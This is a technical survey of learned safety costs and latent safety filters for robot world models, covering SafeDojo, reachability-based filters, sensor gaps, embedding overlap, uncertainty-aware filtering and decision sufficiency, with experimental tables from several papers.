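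SafeDojo trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. No simulator provides a safety cost when the robot works in a kitchen or workshop, so SafeDojo learns to predict one. Training takes place inside a world model built from the video generator Wan 2.2.

The policy proposes eight control steps at a time, and the world model generates the eight frames that would follow, along with its latent states. An image classifier scores each frame for task success. A small network, the safety head, takes the proposed actions and the latent state from before the eight steps, and outputs the probability of touching an obstacle at each step.

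The predicted cost of a trajectory is the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. Four steps at a probability of 0.9 and zero elsewhere would give 0.225, just above the limit, while three such steps would give 0.169. SafeDojo samples 16 trajectories from the same starting point and standardises their rewards and costs within the group. It favours trajectories for which reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is high. The multiplier $\lambda$ follows the usual Lagrangian update, using the group's average predicted cost.

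For each of the four groups of tasks, the world model and safety head learn from 750 simulated trajectories with a collision and 750 without. The world model learns to generate video, and the safety head has its own training schedule, so the collision labels appear not to affect the latent state. The safety head takes this state as input, and its output affects the policy only through the policy's training objective.

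The simulated tests use SafeLIBERO, in which a robot arm has to complete tasks among obstacles. The obstacles stand near the target object at Level I and along the arm's path at Level II, which the agents never trained on. The baselines in the table are OpenVLA-OFT, which is the starting policy; SafeVLA, which trains under a cost constraint without a world model; and WMPO, which trains in a world model without a cost. The fourth column is the share of completed tasks that involved a collision, computed from the second and third columns.

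| Method | Level I: completed | Level I: completed without collision | Level I: share with collision | Level II: completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% | 43.4% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% | 49.5% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% | 46.1% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo completes 8.25 percentage points more tasks without a collision than SafeVLA at Level I, but the two are practically equal at Level II. Its advantage at Level I comes from completing more tasks, since collisions occur in about the same share of both methods' completed tasks. SafeDojo's advantage over WMPO comes from both completing more tasks and having fewer collisions.

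An ablation on a single task suggests that the learned cost helps. Removing the safety head lowered the collision-free completion rate from 48 to 38 percent. The rate fell from 48 to 36 percent when the reward and cost estimates used only predicted future states instead of the current state and proposed actions. Errors in those predictions are a likely reason.

On a real Franka arm, SafeDojo completed 70 percent of trials without a collision, averaged over five tasks, the best result among the methods. To adapt to the real robot, it used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe robot data. The paper advises caution because there were few trials.

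### A filter that judges imagined outcomes

A latent safety filter leaves the policy unchanged and checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one designed for failures that are easy to see but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of an open bag.

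The filter has three learned parts. A world model encodes the camera images as $z$ and predicts the next embedding for a given action. A failure classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to be positive for safe images and negative for images that show a failure. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}} \sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\ \delta - \ell(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}} \sum_{\text{failed}} \max(0,\ \delta + \ell(z))$$

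The margin $\delta$ prevents the classifier from outputting zero everywhere. The loss averages each sum separately, so 100 failed images have the same total weight as 10,000 safe ones.

The classifier recognises a spill only once it is visible. The third part, a safety value $V$, has to recognise when a spill has become unavoidable:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

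Here $z'$ is the embedding that the world model predicts after action $a$. Suppose the arm has just jerked the bag upwards. Nothing has fallen out yet, so $\ell(z) = 0.8$, but every action leads to a spill with a value of $-0.6$. Then $V(z) = -0.6$, although the current image looks safe. If slowing down would instead keep the value at 0.5, then $V(z) = 0.5$.

This applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to embeddings, with a minimum instead of a maximum because low values mean danger here. The safety value assumes the robot takes the best available action, so it describes whether the robot can still avoid danger.

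Nakamura and colleagues train $V$ and a matching safety policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each imagined run starts from a recorded observation. In their simplest task, the runs end after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. The robot doesn't move during this stage, so it causes no further violations, but the world model needs recorded failures beforehand.

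During use, the filter predicts the embedding that would follow the proposed action. If that embedding's value exceeds a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over for that step.

The failure labels can shape the encoder in simulation but not on the real robot. In simulation, the classifier trains together with a recurrent world model that also reconstructs images. On the real robot, the encoder is DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images. Its weights stay fixed, and the classifier trains afterwards.

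The fixed encoder compresses an image very little, from $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ numbers to 98,304 (256 patches with 384 numbers each). FCSRL's encoder has to represent an image with only 128 numbers, so it matters much more which details its training targets favour.

### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

The first experiment measures what the filter loses by working from images. A simulated car drives at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 2,000 trajectories of random driving, with an overhead image and the car's heading as the observation. The task is simple enough that the unsafe set can be computed almost exactly.

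The image-based filter classified states as safe or unsafe almost as accurately as a filter that received the car's true position, the exact dynamics and the exact obstacle, with F1 scores of 0.984 and 0.987 respectively. It misclassified 1.4 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 percent for the other filter, but it more often misclassified safe states as unsafe. In tests from 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, the image-based filter's safety policy prevented a crash in 240 and the other filter's policy in 246.

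In the second task, which requires contact, a simulated arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may push or tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The policy is DreamerV3, an agent trained in a world model, with a penalty for toppling a block. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. The failure classifier responded only at step 28, by which time the blocks had fallen.

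Nakamura and colleagues also filtered the same policy with SQRL, Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic, which uses the same recursion as the feasibility score. They used the same world model and classifier for SQRL, and trained it with a policy that always picks the action with the lowest estimated risk. Each row covers 50 starting positions.

| Filter | Lifted without toppling | Toppled a block | Neither |
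|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduces the failures from 18 to 10 without leaving any task unfinished. The stricter SQRL filter prevents almost as many failures, but the arm rarely lifts the block when using it. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that SQRL is very sensitive to its threshold. They report only one threshold, 0.4, for their own filter in this task, so the table doesn't show whether their filter is less sensitive.

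The real-robot dataset has 1,300 trajectories of a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 an operator grasped the bag without spilling, and in 150 the operator spilled some. The lead author marked the first frame of failure in each trajectory by hand, which took about 2.5 hours. The method therefore needs human labels, but only one per trajectory.

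They then tested the filter on two policies that imitate human demonstrations. The weaker one was trained on demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed, and had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, it spilled at least one sweet in 11 of 15 runs with a successful grasp, and in some runs it lost about 85 percent of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The paper gives these rates as 73.4 and 26.4 percent. If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

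The stronger policy grasped the bag by the middle. With or without the filter, it spilled a single sweet in one of 15 runs, so the filter did not visibly interfere with a policy that already rarely spilled. The same filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of two other colours and on a black tablecloth, but not from M&M's bags that moved differently.

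## When does an embedding lose the information that safety depends on?

A latent safety filter decides whether to allow a proposed action using only that action and the embedding. If the encoder gives two situations the same embedding, the filter has to treat the action the same way in both, even when it is safe in one and causes a violation in the other. This problem is called aliasing.

When an embedding maps safe and unsafe states to the same point, which is called aliasing, no classifier, threshold or safety value computed from it can tell them apart. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) distinguishes two causes: the sensors never recorded the difference, or the encoder discarded it. A second encoder that reads the same observation can recover the difference only if the first encoder discarded it.

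Neural encoders rarely map two images to exactly the same vector, so in practice the problem is that safe and unsafe transitions can fall in the same small region of the embedding space. Suppose 100 recorded transitions fall in one such region and 8 of them led to a violation. A filter that treats the whole region alike must either reject the 92 safe transitions or admit the 8 unsafe ones. Rejecting half of them at random would on average reject 46 safe transitions and admit 4 unsafe ones. Rejecting the whole region is worthwhile only if a violation is more than $92/8 = 11.5$ times as bad as a needless rejection. A classifier that predicts a risk of 8 percent everywhere in the region would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish the safe transitions from the unsafe ones.

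### Dangers that a camera does not show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies the case where the sensors don't capture the information that safety depends on. An estimation gap exists when the observations don't reveal whether a violation is happening now. A prediction gap exists when a violation is visible once it happens, but earlier observations don't show that it is coming. Kim et al. built a robot task for each gap and compared a world model trained on colour images with one that also had a second sensor.

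In one experiment, a Franka arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax had to stay below 72°C. Overheated wax often looks partly melted, but a colour camera does not measure temperature, which created an estimation gap. An infrared camera provided a second input and supplied the failure labels. The policy under test left the pan on the hotplate, so the safety filter had to lift it in time. With both cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed in 85 percent of trials.

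In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. Spilling more than five grains counted as a violation. The colour camera shows a spill but not whether the bottle is full. Here the second sensor was a touch sensor on the gripper. In 50 runs with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake once.

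In a simulated version of the wax task, a car heats up while it is on a hot disk, but the colour image shows it as burnt only after it has left the disk. The safety filter trained on colour images learned to keep the car on the disk, where it overheats but never looks burnt. With infrared images as well, the filter learned to drive the car off the disk in time.

### Two diagnostics

Both gaps can be diagnosed from recorded data. For the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues ask how much an encoded observation $X$ reveals about the current safety label $Y$. They train a linear probe to predict the label and use its average loss to bound the mutual information between the two:

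$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \ \ge\ \frac{H(Y) - \text{loss of the probe}}{H(Y)}$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the loss of a prediction based only on the overall share of unsafe steps. A ratio of 0 means the observation adds nothing to this prediction, and a ratio of 1 means the observation determines the label. If 10 percent of steps are unsafe, $H(Y) \approx 0.325$, and a probe with a loss of 0.25 recovers about 23 percent of the information.

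The table gives the estimated ratio, the probe's accuracy, and its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe steps and its accuracy on unsafe steps.

| Task and sensor | Information ratio | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
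| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

On the wax task, the probe recovers only about a fifth of the information from colour images, even though its accuracy is 87 percent. This ratio is a lower bound, and a nonlinear network might extract more. The ratio also can't be used to detect a prediction gap. For example, colour images score 0.962 on the rice task because a spill is visible once it has happened.

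To look for prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues give the world model three steps of held-out observations, let it predict 16 steps from the actions alone, and compare the predicted safety labels with the recorded ones. On the wax task, the colour-only model wrongly predicted a violation in 14.9 percent of all cases, against 0.4 percent for the model with both cameras. In one example, it predicted overheating while the arm was lifting the pan. This may explain why its filter left the pan where it was, since a safety policy gains little by lifting if the model predicts that lifting is as dangerous as waiting. Comparing missed violations would not have revealed the problem, because by the paper's figures the colour-only model missed about 18 percent of the violations and the two-camera model about 20 percent.

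On the rice task, the second diagnostic nearly missed the gap as well. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for safe outcomes, were 0.988 without touch and 0.991 with it. The reported figures imply that the two models disagreed in at most about 1 percent of cases. The model with touch was right in 75 percent of those cases. The moments just before a spill, when a filter has to act, are probably too small a part of the data to affect the average.

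### Two remedies and their costs

For the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that receives only colour images but must reconstruct both the colour and infrared images, so the robot needs the infrared camera only while collecting training data. The F1 score for 16-step predictions rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that receives both images. With the new filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

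It still had no reliable estimate of the temperature. Its information ratio was 0.15, no better than before, because an extra reconstruction target adds no information to the input. If the infrared scale is linear, the filter intervened at about 67°C on average, with a standard deviation of about 4°C. The filter with both cameras intervened at about 71°C, with a standard deviation of about 1.5°C. The safety policy learned that lifting helps, but not when to lift. A filter that lifted every pan immediately would also have succeeded in all 20 trials, so the lift rate has to be read together with the intervention temperature.

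For the rice task, they kept the world model unchanged and made the filter stricter by conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples. They recorded 50 spills and set the threshold to the sixth-smallest spill probability that the model had predicted for them. The robot carries out an action sequence only if its predicted spill probability is below this threshold. A new sequence that leads to a spill, drawn from the same distribution, then passes the filter with a probability of at most $6/51$, or about 12 percent. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. The table shows how often the robot poured, in 50 trials per cell.

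| World model | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The two filters are equally safe, and both are close to the target. But the colour-only filter rejects 82 percent of the harmless pours, about twice as many as the filter with touch. It allows pours from full and empty bottles at nearly the same rate, as expected if it cannot distinguish them. The guarantee assumes that new spills resemble the 50 recorded ones, so a policy that tilts the bottle differently would need a new calibration.

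### Counting the safe actions that a filter must reject

Since calibration can hold the rate of missed violations at a chosen level for any embedding, a poor embedding reveals itself in the safe actions that the filter rejects. Mootz and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the overlap. They group similar embeddings into clusters and similar actions into bins, and treat each combination of a cluster and a bin as one cell. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe transitions, the overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one:

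$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j > 0} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose the data consist of the region with 92 safe and 8 unsafe transitions, a second cell with 400 safe ones, and a third with 8 safe and 92 unsafe. The overlap is $(92 + 8)/500 = 20$ percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell and admits no recorded violation must reject both mixed cells, and therefore at least 20 percent of the safe transitions. The same argument proves the bound in general.

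A single unsafe transition makes a whole cell count toward the overlap, so the overlap depends on cell size and the amount of data. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within the same cell. The overlap can therefore be used to compare embeddings at the same resolution, but it does not predict how many safe actions a particular filter will reject.

Mootz and colleagues used it to compare three existing designs, which differ in where the safety labels enter:

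- With a frozen world model, the labels train only a classifier on top of an embedding learned without them. Some versions add a projector, a small network that transforms the embedding first. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, use one because distances between raw embeddings are often a poor measure of similarity to a failure. A projector can bring out what the embedding contains but cannot restore what the encoder dropped.
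- With joint training, the world model's own loss includes the error in predicting the labels. Mootz and colleagues place SafeDreamer in this group.
- With a separate encoder, a second network learns from the labels alone, and the planner keeps using the unchanged world model. They count SRPL's steps-to-cost model as an example.

The test environment is a simulated U-shaped maze in which a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block stands at a random place in each episode. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. An action is five pushes, and it counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead.

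The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions. Mootz and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on each embedding and calibrated each one to admit 2 percent of unsafe actions. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair have the same ball, goal and action, and differ only in the position of the block, which makes the action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

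| Measure | Frozen world model | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions rejected | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Unsafe actions admitted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions admitted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder is clearly the best. It rejects about half as many safe actions as the other designs at the same overall miss rate, and it is the only one that reliably detects the block. The frozen world model gives the two scenes of a pair practically identical embeddings, although the block is in the images. That model learned by predicting its own next embedding and the actions, and both objectives can let an encoder discard an obstacle.

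Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of its goals, but 37 percent of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11 percent in contact with the block. The separate encoder's filter reduced these rates to 6 and 1 percent. The other two filters allowed wall contact in at most 1 percent of episodes, but they stopped the planner short of the goal in over 60 percent of the episodes with a reachable goal.

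It is less certain that labels work better in a separate encoder in general. The separate encoder was a convolutional network and the other two were transformers, so the designs differed in more than their labels. Joint training was run only once, with one weight for the label loss. A different weight might have preserved the block, since FCSRL did better on PointGoal2 when it combined the two kinds of loss in one encoder. In the planner test, the separate encoder kept the classifier it had been trained with, while the others used newly trained ones. All results come from one maze, and the calibration covers random actions rather than those the planner proposes.

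The ranking was the same with 50 or 200 clusters as with 100. With 50 clusters, the separate encoder's overlap was 52 to 54 percent, and the others' was at least 97 percent. With 200 clusters, the separate encoder's overlap was 37 percent, and the others' was at least 78 percent.

### Safe futures without evidence

The overlap is calculated from recorded transitions, so it doesn't cover situations missing from the data. A world model predicts a next embedding for any action, even one unlike those it was trained on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on such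 predictions would learn that the region is harmless.

The predicted embedding looks ordinary, so checking it alone would not reveal the error. Seo and colleagues therefore check the transition that led to it. Their method, UNISafe, adds 5 or 10 small networks that each predict the next embedding as a Gaussian distribution $\hat f_k$ from the current embedding and the action. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to diverge where they had none. Their disagreement is the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

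$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k)$$

Here $H$ is a form of entropy. The first term measures the spread of the combined prediction, and the second subtracts the noise that each network already predicts, so a process doesn't count as unfamiliar just because it is noisy. For two one-dimensional predictions with means 4 apart, the divergence is about 0.68 if both have a variance of 1, but only 0.12 if both have a variance of 16.

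Conformal calibration on familiar trajectories sets the threshold $\epsilon$. In the simulations, at least 95 percent of new familiar trajectories should have no more than 5 percent of their transitions above it. The filter then treats high uncertainty as a failure in its own right, by replacing the classifier's output $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell(z, u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

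where $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. The safety value trained on this signal lets the filter intervene before the robot reaches unfamiliar territory. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot stops.

Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with the ordinary latent safety filter. In the driving task, a car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data were 1,000 careful trajectories and 50 random ones. In the block task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack, and it was tested across 1,000 starting positions. On a real arm, they replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse.

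| Test | No filter | Latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: unsafe states classified as safe | – | 30% | 5% |
| Car: stayed safe from 181 difficult starts | – | 63% | 82% |
| Blocks, DreamerV3 policy: failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Blocks, DreamerV3 policy: unfinished | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Blocks, imitation policy: failed | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Blocks, imitation policy: unfinished | 4% | 7% | 28% |
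| Jenga: tower collapsed | – | 82% | 8% |

With the imitation policy, the ordinary filter did more harm than good, while UNISafe cut failures by about two thirds. But UNISafe also left more tasks unfinished and interfered more. With the DreamerV3 policy, it overrode 38 percent of actions, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary filter. The Jenga replays contain only failures, so we can't tell from them how often the filter would have blocked a successful move.

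UNISafe's advantage depends on how much is missing from the data. In the car simulation, its balanced accuracy was 93 percent with 10 random trajectories, compared with 79 percent for the ordinary filter. With 500, both reached 97 percent.

The calibration limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions pass as familiar. UNISafe also doesn't prevent aliasing, because its networks take the embedding as input rather than the image. If the encoder maps a strange obstacle to an embedding that was common in training, the networks' predictions will agree and the uncertainty will stay low. In a Jenga demonstration, a strong change in the scene's appearance did raise the uncertainty and stop the robot, so the method can detect some unfamiliar images. Seo and colleagues also caution that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations.

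### When an embedding is good enough for decisions

An embedding needs to preserve only the differences between scenes that call for different decisions. Li and Shen (2026) formalize this idea in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*. They call a representation decision-sufficient if the best controller that uses it can achieve the same average loss as the best controller with full state information. Both controllers must choose among the same options under the same loss.

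When a controller falls short of that standard, Li and Shen divide the excess loss into three parts:

$$R_{\text{fitted}} - R_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(R_Z - R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{(R_{\mathcal{D}} - R_Z)}_{\text{accessibility}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{fitted}} - R_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{fitting}}$$

$R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest loss possible with full information, $R_Z$ is the lowest possible with the representation, and $R_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the lowest possible with the type of controller in use, such as a linear one. $R_{\text{fitted}}$ is the loss of the trained controller. In the region with 8 unsafe transitions out of 100, if each violation adds a loss of 1 and each needless rejection adds 0.05, admitting every transition gives a total loss of 8 and rejecting every transition gives 4.6. With full information, the loss would be zero. The information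 gap is therefore 0.046 per transition, and further training on the same embedding cannot close it.

In the maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues also trained their classifier on the full state of the simulator, including the block's exact position. It rejected 25.9 percent of safe actions, compared with 16.1 percent with the separate encoder. The full state is missing no information, so these rejections must come from the classifier and its training. Because a rejection rate combines the effects of all three gaps, the scene pairs are better evidence that the frozen world model's embedding had lost information about the block.

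Li and Shen also show that comparing situations two at a time can miss a loss of information. For example, suppose a robot can turn left, turn right or brake. One situation has an obstacle on the left, another has an obstacle on the right, and in a third a vehicle close behind makes braking dangerous. Any two of these situations have a safe action in common, but all three together have none. If all three share an embedding, every policy is unsafe in at least one of them, and even a random choice picks the dangerous action with a probability of at least one third in some situation.

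The experiments concern language models, not reinforcement learning agents. A controller decides whether a model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse, using the governing policy text and two on/off features extracted from the model's internal activations. On 96 test situations with human ratings, where losses ranged from 0 to 1, the best possible rule using these inputs had a higher average loss than full information would allow. The difference was 0.117 with one feature extractor and 0.108 with the other.

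The same calculation is harder for a robot's embedding. With two on/off features, many situations share a code, and the best decision for each code can be computed exactly. With a continuous embedding, nearly every recorded situation has its own vector, so an unrestricted rule could assign the correct decision to each one, and the information gap would appear to be zero. Mootz and colleagues therefore group embeddings into cells.

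### Checks on held-out data

A low average prediction error does not show that an embedding is safe to use. An encoder that drops the block can predict its own next embedding very accurately, because the embedding no longer includes the block. Even an average over safety labels can mislead, as the nearly equal F1 scores on the rice task show. A more useful check is to test the filter's decisions on whole episodes that were not used for training or calibration, since neighbouring steps within an episode are nearly identical.

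A designer should measure a filter's miss rate as the share of unsafe actions it fails to reject. Dividing by all actions would make the rate look low when most actions are safe. The miss rate means little without the share of safe actions rejected, since a filter that rejects everything misses nothing. To compare two embeddings, a designer can calibrate both filters to the same miss rate and then compare how many safe actions each rejects, as Kim and colleagues did with full and empty bottles.

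An evaluation should also report both rates for each type of hazard. Suppose a test set has 900 unsafe actions that involve a wall and 100 that involve a block, and the filter misses 3 of the wall actions and 15 of the block actions. The overall miss rate is only 1.8 percent, but the rate for the block is 15 percent, much as in the maze experiment. Conformal calibration on all hazards together guarantees only the overall rate. Calibrating separately for each type at a level of 2 percent would take at least 49 held-out examples of each, because the method needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ examples for a level $\delta$. A designer who can stage scenes or use a simulator can also test directly whether the encoder has kept the information about a hazard, by using pairs of scenes that differ only in that hazard.

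Ordinary held-out episodes come from the same source as the training data, so they contain few hazards that the training data lack. A designer can test how a system handles unfamiliar hazards by leaving one type out of training and including it in the test. Seo and colleagues did this with a simulated car whose training data contained no failures. Their filter correctly classified 93 percent of safe states and 95 percent of unsafe ones. A version that judged unfamiliarity from the embedding without the action recognised only 56 percent of the unsafe states.
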